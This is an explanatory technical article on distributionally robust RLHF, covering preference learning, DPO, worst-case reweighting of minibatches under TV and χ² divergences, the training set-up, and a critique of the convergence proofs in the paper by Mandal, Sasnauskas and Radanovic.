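# Distributionally robust RLHF against prompt distribution shift

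## Prompt shift and the worst-case training objective

Distributionally robust RLHF fine-tunes a language model on human preferences so that it keeps working when users' prompts differ from the prompts in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they chose. The comparisons come from a fixed dataset with its own mix of prompts, perhaps a lot of casual conversation and a little mathematics. Ordinary training minimises the average error over that mix, so a model can do well overall and still do badly on a kind of prompt that is rare in the dataset. If users send that kind of prompt more often, the model's average error rises. A difference between the prompt mix in training and in use is called prompt distribution shift.

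*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, by Debmalya Mandal, Paulius Sasnauskas and Goran Radanovic, replaces the average over the training mix with the worst average over a set of nearby mixes. It does this for each of the standard ways of learning from preferences. The paper was a preprint in March 2025, was later revised, and became a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

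### Learning from preference pairs

Each record in a preference dataset is a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$: a prompt, the answer an annotator chose and the answer the annotator rejected. To get a training signal out of such choices, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of choosing one answer over another depend only on the gap between their rewards:

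$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

With equal rewards the choice is a coin toss. With a lead of 2, people choose the better answer about 88% of the time.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$ from the data. Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as minimising

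$$L_R(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

The logarithm is always negative, so the minus sign makes the loss positive, and the loss shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows. The loss is about 0.13 for a triple on which the chosen answer leads by 2, and about 2.13 for one on which it trails by 2. The robust method uses these per-example losses to determine which examples get more weight.

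In the second stage the reward model scores answers written by the policy, meaning the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers to each prompt. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

The average of the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model at the start of this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards answers on which the reward model is inaccurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers. The usual algorithm for this stage is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which raises the reward in limited steps.

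Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, starts from the known solution of the problem above, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

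$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and is very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the remaining terms into the reward-model loss yields a loss on the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

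(Readers who go to the paper by Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic should know that its robust version of this formula lacks the leading minus sign and the expectation. The loss defined just after it has both.)

### The worst case within a radius

All of these objectives are averages over the training distribution $D$. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) asks for parameters that do well on the least favourable distribution in a chosen set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. For a model with parameters $\theta$ and a loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ on example $z$, the problem is

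$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q\,:\, d(Q,P)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big].$$

$P$ is the training distribution, $d$ a distance between distributions and $\rho$ the radius. The distributions $Q$ within that radius of $P$ form the uncertainty set. The inner maximum corresponds to an adversary who sees the model's losses and chooses the distribution in this set with the highest expected loss. At $\rho = 0$ the set contains only $P$, so the problem reduces to ordinary training. In practice, training approximates the inner maximum by reweighting the examples in each minibatch.

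If the prompt mix in use lies inside the uncertainty set, the model's expected loss on it cannot exceed the worst-case value. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the formulation does not ensure that a robust model beats an ordinary one when the actual shift is milder than the worst case. In their experiments, the robust models did better on hard inputs but had moderately worse average performance. They also note that some DRO work shrinks the set's radius as the dataset grows, because the set only has to cover sampling error. Protection against a real shift requires a radius that stays fixed regardless of dataset size.

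A common family of distances, and the one that matters here, is the φ-divergences:

$$D_\varphi(Q,P) = \sum_z P(z)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\right),$$

with $\varphi$ convex and $\varphi(1)=0$. The ratio $Q(z)/P(z)$ is the factor by which the adversary inflates or deflates example $z$, and $\varphi$ sets the charge for doing so. Two cases recur:

- Total variation (TV) distance has $\varphi(s)=\tfrac12|s-1|$, which gives $\tfrac12\sum_z |Q(z)-P(z)|$. This is the share of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
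- χ² divergence has $\varphi(s)=(s-1)^2$, which gives $\sum_z (Q(z)-P(z))^2/P(z)$. Duchi and Namkoong put a factor of ½ in front, so the same radius can mean different things in different papers.

Suppose 90% of training prompts are chat and 10% are maths, but in use the split is 70% to 30%. The TV distance is $\tfrac12(0.2+0.2) = 0.2$, meaning that a fifth of the probability has moved. The χ² divergence is $0.04/0.9 + 0.04/0.1 \approx 0.44$, nearly all of it from maths, whose share has tripled. If the training split were 50/50 instead, the TV distance would still be 0.2, but the χ² divergence would be only 0.16. For the same amount of probability moved, the χ² divergence is therefore larger when the shift increases the share of a rare prompt type, while the TV distance is the same.

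Suppose the model's average loss is 0.3 on chat and 0.8 on maths. Its average loss is then 0.35 on the training mix and 0.45 on the mix in use. A robust objective with TV radius 0.2 will be at least 0.45, and usually more, because the adversary reweights individual examples and can move a fifth of the probability from the easiest to the hardest, whatever their subject.

The figure of 0.2 also depends on users' maths prompts being the same sort as those in training. If the training set has school algebra and users bring olympiad problems, the distance is $\tfrac12(0.2+0.1+0.3)=0.3$, and reweighting the training prompts can reproduce only part of the shift.

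### What the uncertainty set covers

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic describe their aim as robustness to shifts in prompts. In the reward-model and DPO objectives, though, the maximum runs over distributions of whole triples. For the reward model,

$$\min_r \; \max_{D\,:\,\mathrm{TV}(D,\,D_{\text{src}})\le\rho} \; -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\Big],$$

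where $D_{\text{src}}$ is the source of the training data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write out what such a distribution contains: the probability of the prompt, times the probability of the two answers given the prompt, times the probability of the annotator's choice between them. An adversary who controls the whole product can change any of its factors. Prompt shifts are certainly among the possibilities. If the prompts change and the other factors stay fixed, the TV distance between triples equals the TV distance between prompts, so the shift from 90/10 to 70/30 sits at 0.2 on either count. But the set also contains distributions with the same prompts and different answers or labels.

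Robustness to shifts in preference labels can weaken or erase the preference a reward model learns, even when the prompts stay the same. Consider a dataset with one prompt and two answers, A and B, where 80% of annotators choose A. Ordinary training produces a reward model that predicts an 80% preference for A. With a TV radius of 0.2, the adversary can reweight the votes to 60/40, and the robust optimum is a prediction of 60%. At a radius of 0.3 or more, the adversary can reach an even split, and the robust optimum is to express no preference. An uncertainty set over prompts alone would leave the prediction at 80%.

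Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, analyse this difference in ordinary prediction problems, calling the two cases joint DRO (inputs and labels shift together) and marginal DRO (only the inputs shift). The joint objective is an upper bound on the marginal one, and the bound is loose unless the input fully determines the label. They argue that the joint adversary targets high observed loss, which can be random noise, rather than inputs with high expected loss. Their marginal version first averages out the label noise for each input. That requires either several labels per input or an assumption that expected loss varies smoothly across inputs, and a preference dataset with one judgement per prompt lacks the repeated labels. The triple-level objective is therefore easier to train, but it is more conservative wherever annotators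 disagree.

Policy optimisation is different, because there the policy writes the answers and no labels enter. The robust objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{D\,:\,\mathrm{TV}(D,\,D_{\text{src}})\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

with $D$ now a distribution over prompts only. (The adversary minimises because the quantity is a reward.) This matches the stated aim exactly, but the reward model stays fixed throughout, so this stage offers no protection if $r$ itself is wrong on the prompts the adversary favours.

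Preference data determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt, for example, changes none of the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues show that these constants don't affect the best policy in ordinary KL-regularised training. In the robust objective they can matter, because the adversary compares prompts with one another, and a prompt may look bad only because the reward model's constant for it happens to be low.

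Prompt shift is a separate problem from corrupt data and changing preferences. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) studies datasets in which some fraction of the preference pairs is corrupt, for instance because an attacker flipped the feedback. Xu and colleagues study users whose preferences differ from those of the annotators even on identical prompts. Under pure prompt shift, the data are sound and people's preferences are stable, and only the prompts change. Remedies for prompt shift and for corruption can conflict. A flipped label tends to produce a high loss, so a method that emphasises high-loss examples will give more weight to the records that a corruption-robust method should discount.

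### Prompts outside the training distribution

A φ-divergence set of the kind used here contains only reweightings of the training distribution. The adversary can triple the share of maths prompts, but it cannot add, at any radius, a kind of prompt that the training distribution never produces. For χ² this follows from the definition, because the divergence is infinite whenever $Q$ puts probability where $P$ has none. By its literal definition, a TV ball of radius 0.2 includes distributions that put up to a fifth of their probability on new prompts, but Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature uses a restricted TV set that excludes them. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic do the same in effect, because their proofs and algorithms only reweight training examples. Sets based on Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability has to move between examples, can include new examples,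 though Duchi and Namkoong describe these distances as computationally harder to handle.

The worst-case guarantee may not cover an outside benchmark. If none of the benchmark's prompts could have come from the training distribution, its TV distance from that distribution is 1, the largest possible value, so it falls outside the uncertainty set for every radius below 1, even on the looser definition. A robust model may still do better on such a benchmark, because what it learned from hard training prompts may carry over to new ones, but that is a hypothesis for experiments to test.

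## Training step by step: reward model, PPO and DPO

Finding the worst distribution over a whole dataset would require computing the loss on every preference pair before every update. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic instead look for the worst distribution within each minibatch, the small random sample of examples used for a single training step. They take this approach from Levy, Carmon and colleagues, who used it in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) to train digit and image classifiers.

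### The reward model

Algorithm 1 in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* trains the reward model. It repeats five steps:

1. Draw a minibatch of $n$ triples at random.
2. Compute the loss $\ell_i$ of each triple under the current reward model.
3. Find the worst-case weights $q^\star$, which maximise $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$ among all weightings that sum to one and lie within distance $\rho$ of equal weights.
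4. Multiply each triple's gradient by its weight and add them up: $g = \sum_i q_i^\star \nabla \ell_i$.
5. Move the parameters a small step against $g$. If that takes them outside the allowed range, return them to the nearest point inside it.

Step 4 treats the weights as constants, which gives the right gradient even though they depend on the model through the losses. A small change in the parameters shifts the optimal weights, but because those weights maximise the loss, the shift has no first-order effect on it. The robust method needs no extra pass through the network because ordinary training already computes the per-example losses, and only the averaging changes.

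The worst case in a minibatch is, on average, milder than the worst case in the dataset. With a batch of one, the single example has weight 1 at any radius, so robust training reduces to ordinary training. Levy and colleagues found that the gap became negligible in their experiments with batches as small as ten. They used χ² divergence and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. Their finding may not hold for TV distance, because the TV objective depends heavily on the single highest loss, and a small batch will rarely contain the highest losses in the dataset.

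After the last iteration, Algorithm 1 returns the average of the parameters from all iterations, because noisy gradient steps tend to circle a minimum without settling on it. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the loss at the average of several parameter settings cannot exceed the average of their losses. The robust loss is convex when the reward is linear in the parameters, as the convergence proof assumes. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, since a point halfway between two good networks can be a bad network. For general reward models, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic therefore keep the best model they encounter during training. The March 2025 version of *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* also allowed averaging here, on the grounds that averaged models often perform well on out-of-distribution data. Choosing the best model by average validation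 accuracy would mean selecting it by the ordinary objective instead of the robust one.

### Where the weight goes

For TV distance, one can find the worst-case weights by hand. Every example starts with weight $1/n$, and the TV distance is the total weight moved from some examples to others. The adversary can move up to $\rho$. Moving a little weight from example $i$ to example $j$ raises the loss in proportion to $\ell_j - \ell_i$, so the adversary takes weight from the lowest-loss examples first and gives it all to the highest-loss example. That example ends up with weight $\min(1/n + \rho, 1)$.

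A batch of five comparisons might have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 2.0. A loss of 0.2 means that the reward model gave the recorded choice a probability of 82%, and a loss of 2.0 means that it gave it 14%.

| Weighting | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| TV, ρ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.22 |
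| TV, ρ = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.54 |
| TV, ρ = 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| χ², ρ = 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 1.26 |

At ρ = 0.2, all of the first example's weight moves to the last, which adds $0.2 \times (2.0 - 0.2) = 0.36$ to the mean. At 0.4, the second example also loses all its weight, and at 0.8 or above the model trains only on the last example.

The χ² row uses the definition with a factor of ½, which is the convention of both Levy and colleagues and Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic. Because this distance depends on squared deviations, it costs less to spread extra weight over several examples than to pile it on one. As long as no weight reaches zero, the solution is

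$$q_i^\star = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{s}\right),$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the mean loss in the batch and $s$ the standard deviation. The robust loss is then $\bar\ell + s\sqrt{2\rho}$, so χ² training amounts to a penalty on the spread of the losses.

A radius of 0.2 usually means different things under the two distances, but in this batch the TV weights at ρ = 0.2 happen to have a χ² divergence of exactly 0.2, so the two rows are easy to compare. Suppose the fourth loss rises from 1.0 to 1.9, almost level with the worst. The TV weights on these two losses stay at 0.20 and 0.40 because they depend only on the order of the losses. The χ² weights become 0.34 and 0.36.

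For reward models, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic used 16 examples per device. With TV weights at ρ = 0.2, the worst of 16 examples has weight $0.0625 + 0.2 \approx 0.26$, about four times its normal share. Three examples get zero weight and a fourth loses a fifth of its weight. One measure of this concentration is the effective sample size, which the documentation of the machine-learning library PyTorch defines as the inverse of the sum of the squared weights. For the 16 examples, it is about nine at ρ = 0.2, four at ρ = 0.4 and barely more than one at ρ = 0.8.

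Random batching softens this. An example at the 95th percentile of loss is the worst in its batch only if the other 15 all have lower losses, which happens 46% of the time, so over many batches its average weight is about 2.5 times normal. At the 99th percentile it is about 3.8 times normal.

These figures depend on $n$, the number of examples in each weight calculation, because the worst example gets $1 + n\rho$ times its normal weight. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic trained on eight GPUs but do not specify whether each GPU calculates weights for its own 16 examples or all eight share one calculation over 128. In a shared batch of 128, the worst example would get nearly 27 times its normal weight at ρ = 0.2. An example at the 99th percentile would average about eight times its normal weight, while one at the 95th would stay close to normal. The same ρ would then focus training on a much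 smaller fraction of examples at the extreme. Under χ², the largest possible multiple grows only with the square root of the batch size, from 3.4 with 16 examples to 8.1 with 128. CVaR caps it at $1/\alpha$ for any batch size.

### Mislabelled and ambiguous pairs

The worst-case weights depend on how high the loss is, not on whether it comes from a wrong label or an unfamiliar prompt. Suppose the reward model correctly scores the better answer 3 points higher than the other. The loss is 0.05 if the annotator's choice was recorded correctly and 3.05 if it was reversed.

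The flipped pair also has a larger gradient. The gradient with respect to the lead between two answers is proportional to the probability the model gives to the answer that the label marks as worse, which is 0.95 for the flipped pair and 0.05 for a correct one. In a batch with 15 correct pairs and one flipped pair, all with leads of 3, the flipped pair's gradient is about 1.3 times as large as the other 15 combined under ordinary training, and about seven times as large at a TV radius of 0.2. If 5% of all labels are wrong, 56% of batches of 16 contain at least one flipped pair.

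Ambiguous pairs cause the same problem more slowly. If annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, even a perfectly calibrated model has an average loss of 0.67 on it, and a loss of 0.92 when the recorded label is the minority's choice. Losses on clear-cut pairs can fall towards zero. As training continues, the worst example in a batch is therefore increasingly likely to be one that people disagree on, and giving it extra weight teaches the model little about unfamiliar prompts. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong raised this objection to joint DRO, and here it applies within a single batch.

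Wrong labels can come from noisy human preferences as well as from attackers, as Mandal and colleagues note in their work on corrupted preference data. Other researchers account for label errors in the loss. For example, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan assume that each label flips with some probability and derive a version of DPO that allows for it. The experiments in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* include reward models trained without one or another of the source datasets, but they don't vary the share of wrong labels. It is therefore unclear how much this weakness matters in practice.

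### Robust policy optimization

Algorithm 2 uses only the prompts from the preference dataset. For each prompt $x_i$ in the minibatch, the current policy generates an answer $y_i$, and the reward model scores it. Subtracting the KL term gives the regularised reward $v_i$, the quantity in square brackets in the policy objective. The worst-case weights now minimise $\sum_i q_i v_i$. Under TV distance, weight moves from the prompts with the highest regularised rewards to the one with the lowest. The reward model's arbitrary per-prompt constants affect which prompts these are.

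Chance also affects which prompts get extra weight, because the ranking uses one sampled answer per prompt while the objective uses the average reward across answers. Suppose two prompts each have answers that score 0 or 2 equally often, so both average 1. If the policy writes a good answer to one and a bad answer to the other, the second gets the extra weight, although the policy is no worse on it. Prompts whose answers vary widely in reward will therefore get extra weight more often than their average reward warrants.

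The update itself is a natural policy gradient step. An ordinary gradient step limits how far the parameters move, but equal moves in parameters can change the policy's answers by very different amounts. The natural gradient corrects for this with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the answer probabilities are to each combination of parameters. Algorithm 2 weights this matrix with the same $q^\star$ as the gradient:

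$$G = \sum_i q_i^\star\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_i)^{\!\top}\Big], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G^{\dagger} g.$$

Here $g$ is the weighted gradient of the regularised reward, $\eta$ is the step size and $G^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $G$, which replaces the inverse when $G$ is not invertible. The update takes smaller steps in directions that would strongly change the answers to heavily weighted prompts. Prompts with zero weight affect neither $g$ nor $G$. Unlike Algorithm 1, this algorithm returns the final policy without averaging.

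The experiments use PPO instead. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic wanted a practical algorithm and chose PPO for its record in language-model training. The Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, so even three million trainable parameters would give it nine trillion entries. PPO controls the size of the change more cheaply. It calculates an advantage $A$, which is how much better an answer turned out than a learned value function predicted, and the ratio $w$ of the answer's probability under the new policy to that under the old one. The PyTorch documentation gives the resulting loss for GRPO, a close relative of PPO:

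$$L = -\min\big(wA,\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

These experiments use $\epsilon = 0.2$, so the policy gains nothing from raising a good answer's probability by more than 20% in one update.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic tried two ways of putting the worst-case weights into PPO. Version A multiplies the rewards or advantages by $q_i^\star$, and version B multiplies the policy loss. On the formula above, the two are identical. A weight is never negative, so it passes straight through the minimum:

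$$\min\big(w\,qA,\;\mathrm{clip}(w)\,qA\big) = q\,\min\big(wA,\;\mathrm{clip}(w)\,A\big).$$

Any systematic difference must come from other parts of the training code. Scaling the rewards also changes what the value function learns to predict. Many PPO implementations standardise the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If they do this after the scaling, a prompt with zero weight can end up with a nonzero advantage.

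Version A did slightly better in early runs, and the main results use it, but the evidence for preferring it is weak. With the 2-billion-parameter model, version A scored higher in 12 of 18 comparisons across six radii and three test sets, with one score for each setting. The largest gap, 61.0 against 51.9 on one test set at ρ = 0.8, comes from an unusually poor result for version B.

### Robust DPO

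Algorithm 3 closely follows Algorithm 1, but the parameters are those of the policy. Each step computes the DPO loss for every triple in the minibatch, finds the worst-case weights and takes a weighted gradient step. The theoretical version uses a step size of $2/\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ iterations and averages the parameters at the end. Since the weights act on labelled triples, wrong labels attract weight, as they do in reward-model training.

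DPO training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero, every loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and every weighting gives the same average loss. After a few updates the losses differ slightly, perhaps 0.692 against 0.694. The TV weights then favor the higher-loss examples as strongly as they would if the losses were widely spread, because the weights depend only on the order of the losses. Early in DPO, the extra weight can therefore go to examples that are barely harder than the rest. A fixed χ² radius has the same effect, since its weights don't change when all the differences between losses shrink in proportion. Levy and colleagues also study a version that replaces the radius with a penalty on the χ² divergence, which makes the weights return to equality as the losses converge.

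### Set-up and cost

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic modified the training code in trl, Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning and preference data. They found the worst-case weights with cvxpy, a Python tool for convex optimization. A general solver isn't necessary, since sorting the losses is enough for TV distance, and Levy and colleagues solve the χ² and CVaR problems in time proportional to $n\log n$. But cvxpy is convenient because switching to another distance means changing one constraint.

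The base models were Gemma-2B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The training data came from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. All three methods used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original network and trains small added matrices, here of rank 32. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$, with a short warm-up and a cosine decay. The optimizer was AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using past gradients, so the plain gradient steps in Algorithms 1 and 3 simplify the actual updates.

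Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic took most settings from earlier work by Yang and colleagues. They did no tuning for the reward models and ran a small search over the learning rate and $\beta$ for PPO. They used the same radius for PPO as for the reward model that scored its answers, so the PPO results reflect both robust stages together.

The times below are for Gemma-2B-it on one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

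| Method | Training examples | Epochs | Batch per device | β | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 400,000 | 2 | 16 | – | 6 hours |
| PPO | 5,000 | 1 | 8 | 0.02 | 10 minutes |
| DPO | 400,000 | 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 5 hours |

PPO and DPO use smaller batches, which makes the reweighting milder at the same radius. If each device computes its own weights, the worst of eight examples gets 2.6 times its normal share at ρ = 0.2, compared with 4.2 times for the worst of 16.

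Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic give one time for each method and no separate figure for ordinary training, so the time added by the weight calculation is unknown. It should be small compared with the network computation, because each problem has only 8 or 16 unknowns if the devices work separately. Searching for a good radius takes far longer. The main reward-model comparison covers ordinary training and six radii, with five runs of each. At six hours a run, that is 210 hours, or almost nine days on the eight-GPU machine.

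## Choosing the distance: what the proofs guarantee and what others use

The training procedure accepts any φ-divergence. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic mainly use TV distance and give three convergence theorems for it. Other researchers have chosen χ² divergence, Kullback–Leibler divergence or Wasserstein distance, and some limit what the adversary may change. A TV radius is easy to interpret because it is a share of probability, but the proofs support TV less well than χ².

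### Theorems 1 and 3

Theorem 1 covers reward models. It assumes a linear reward, $r_\omega(x,y)=\psi(x,y)^\top\omega$, where $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed vector of features with length at most 1 and the parameters satisfy $\|\omega\|\le F$. A network fits this description if only its last layer is trainable, but LoRA changes the features too. For a target error $\varepsilon$, the theorem requires about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps and a minibatch size $n$ with

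$$\frac{n}{\log n} \;\ge\; C\,\frac{F^2(1+2\rho)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant $C$. The expected robust loss of the averaged parameters is then within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps and slightly more than 100 times as many examples in each.

Theorem 3 gives the same rates for DPO with log-linear policies, in which an answer's probability is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))$. It replaces $F$ with $\beta(2b+J)$, where $b$ bounds the norm of $\theta$ and $J$ is the largest gap between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two answers in a pair. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so $J$ can be large when answers are long.

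Both proofs split the error into two parts. Gradient descent on minibatches minimises a surrogate, the average over random minibatches of the worst-case loss within each one. For these models the surrogate is convex, and standard results bound the optimisation error by a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The other part is the gap between the surrogate $\bar L_n$ and the true robust loss $L$. The surrogate underestimates the robust loss, and Lemma 1 is meant to bound by how much. If no loss exceeds $B$,

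$$0\;\le\; L-\bar L_n \;\le\; 3B(1+2\rho)\sqrt{\frac{4+\log n}{n}}.$$

Even if this bound were correct, it would not constrain the gap for the batches in the experiments. With 16 examples and ρ = 0.2, the lemma allows a gap of 2.7B, but no gap can exceed B. The bound drops below B at about 160 examples and reaches 0.1B at about 25,000.

### A counterexample to Lemma 1

The proof represents the adversary's reweighting as a density $r$ on the interval from 0 to 1, where $r(u)$ is the factor applied to examples at a given rank of loss. The error depends on the 2-norm, $\|r\|_2=(\int r^2)^{1/2}$, which the proof bounds using $\|r\|_2\le\|r\|_1$, where $\|r\|_1=\int |r|$. But on this interval the correct inequality is $\|r\|_1\le\|r\|_2$. For example, a density of 100 on 1% of the interval and zero elsewhere has a 1-norm of 1 and a 2-norm of 10. A TV radius ρ limits only the 1-norm of the change.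 The adversary can move a share ρ of the probability onto an arbitrarily small set of examples, so the 2-norm has no upper limit.

The lemma itself also fails for TV. Suppose the loss is B with probability one in a million and 0 otherwise, with ρ = 0.4 and minibatches of n = 10,000 examples. Over the whole distribution, the adversary moves 40% of the probability onto the rare examples, which gives a robust loss of about 0.40B. But only about 1% of minibatches contain a rare example. The worst-case loss is about 0.40B in those minibatches and zero in the rest, so the surrogate is about 0.004B. The gap is therefore about 0.40B, which exceeds the lemma's bound of about 0.20B. With a million examples per minibatch, the gap would still be 0.15B, but the bound would be only 0.02B.

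The same rare loss causes far less trouble for χ² divergence and for CVaR:

| Uncertainty set | Robust loss | Average over minibatches of 10,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV, ρ = 0.4 | 0.400B | 0.004B | 0.396B |
| χ², ρ = 0.4 | 0.0009B | 0.0001B | 0.0008B |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 0.00001B | 0.00001B | about 0 |

This invalidates the proofs of Theorems 1 and 3, but the theorems may still be true. They concern how close the trained model comes to the best one, and a gap that is the same for every model would not change which model is best. A June 2026 revision of *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* still contains the faulty step.

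A related example suggests that Theorem 1 needs an extra condition. In this example, one prompt has two answers whose true rewards differ by 30. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose the worse answer about once in ten trillion comparisons, so no realistic training run contains such a choice, and training keeps widening the predicted reward gap. The gap is 4.6 when the ordinary loss reaches 0.01. With a TV radius of 0.4, however, the adversary can give the reversed choice 40% of the weight. The robust loss at that gap is 1.85, compared with 0.67 at the robust optimum, where the gap is only 0.4. The batch size in Theorem 1 grows with the square of the reward bound, but the number of comparisons needed to see a reversed choice grows exponentially with that bound, so no single constant $C$ can cover every dataset.

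For linear rewards, Algorithm 1 still converges to the minimum of the surrogate, whatever the batch size. In practice the surrogate may even be the better objective. Over a dataset of 400,000 pairs, the exact TV objective at ρ = 0.2 would put a fifth of the weight on the single pair with the highest loss. With minibatches of 16, the surrogate gives no pair more than 4.2 times its normal weight. With the surrogate, though, ρ alone no longer measures the size of the shift the model can withstand.

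### Why χ² and CVaR have better guarantees

Levy and colleagues prove the kind of bound that Lemma 1 was meant to provide. The gap is at most a constant times $B\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log n/n}$ for χ², and at most a constant times $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ for CVaR. The χ² proof works because the radius limits the 2-norm directly, giving $\int r^2\le 1+2\rho$ when the definition includes the factor of ½. CVaR's cap on each weight also limits the 2-norm.

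They also have a bound that covers TV, but it assumes that when examples are ranked by loss, the slope of the curve of loss against rank never exceeds $G$. The gap is then at most a constant times $G/n$ for any φ-divergence, and Theorems 1 and 3 would hold with only about $1/\varepsilon$ examples per minibatch. The one-in-a-million example violates this assumption because the curve jumps from 0 to B. Preference data could violate it too, since a few mislabelled pairs on which the model is confident can have losses far above all the others.

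Levy and colleagues construct cases in which a χ² set with a fixed radius gives a minibatch gradient whose variance does not shrink as the batch grows. If a penalty on the χ² divergence replaces the radius, both the variance and the gap shrink in proportion to $1/n$. The penalised version therefore has the strongest theoretical support for training that reweights minibatches, although its penalty coefficient is harder to interpret than a share of probability.

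### Theorem 2 and policy optimisation

Theorem 2 applies to the natural-gradient method in Algorithm 2, not to the PPO variant used in the experiments. For log-linear policies, it guarantees that the final policy's robust value is within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of the best after about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, with about $1/\varepsilon^4$ prompts per minibatch. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the number of steps but multiplies the batch size by about 10,000.

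The theorem requires that the policy keep overlapping with the optimal one, that the weighted Fisher matrix stay invertible, and that every prompt have at least some minimum probability. It also requires every worst-case weight to be at least some $q_{\min}>0$. In the proof, each step shrinks a measure of distance from the optimal policy by a factor of $1-\eta\beta q_{\min}$, so the proof guarantees no progress if a weight is zero.

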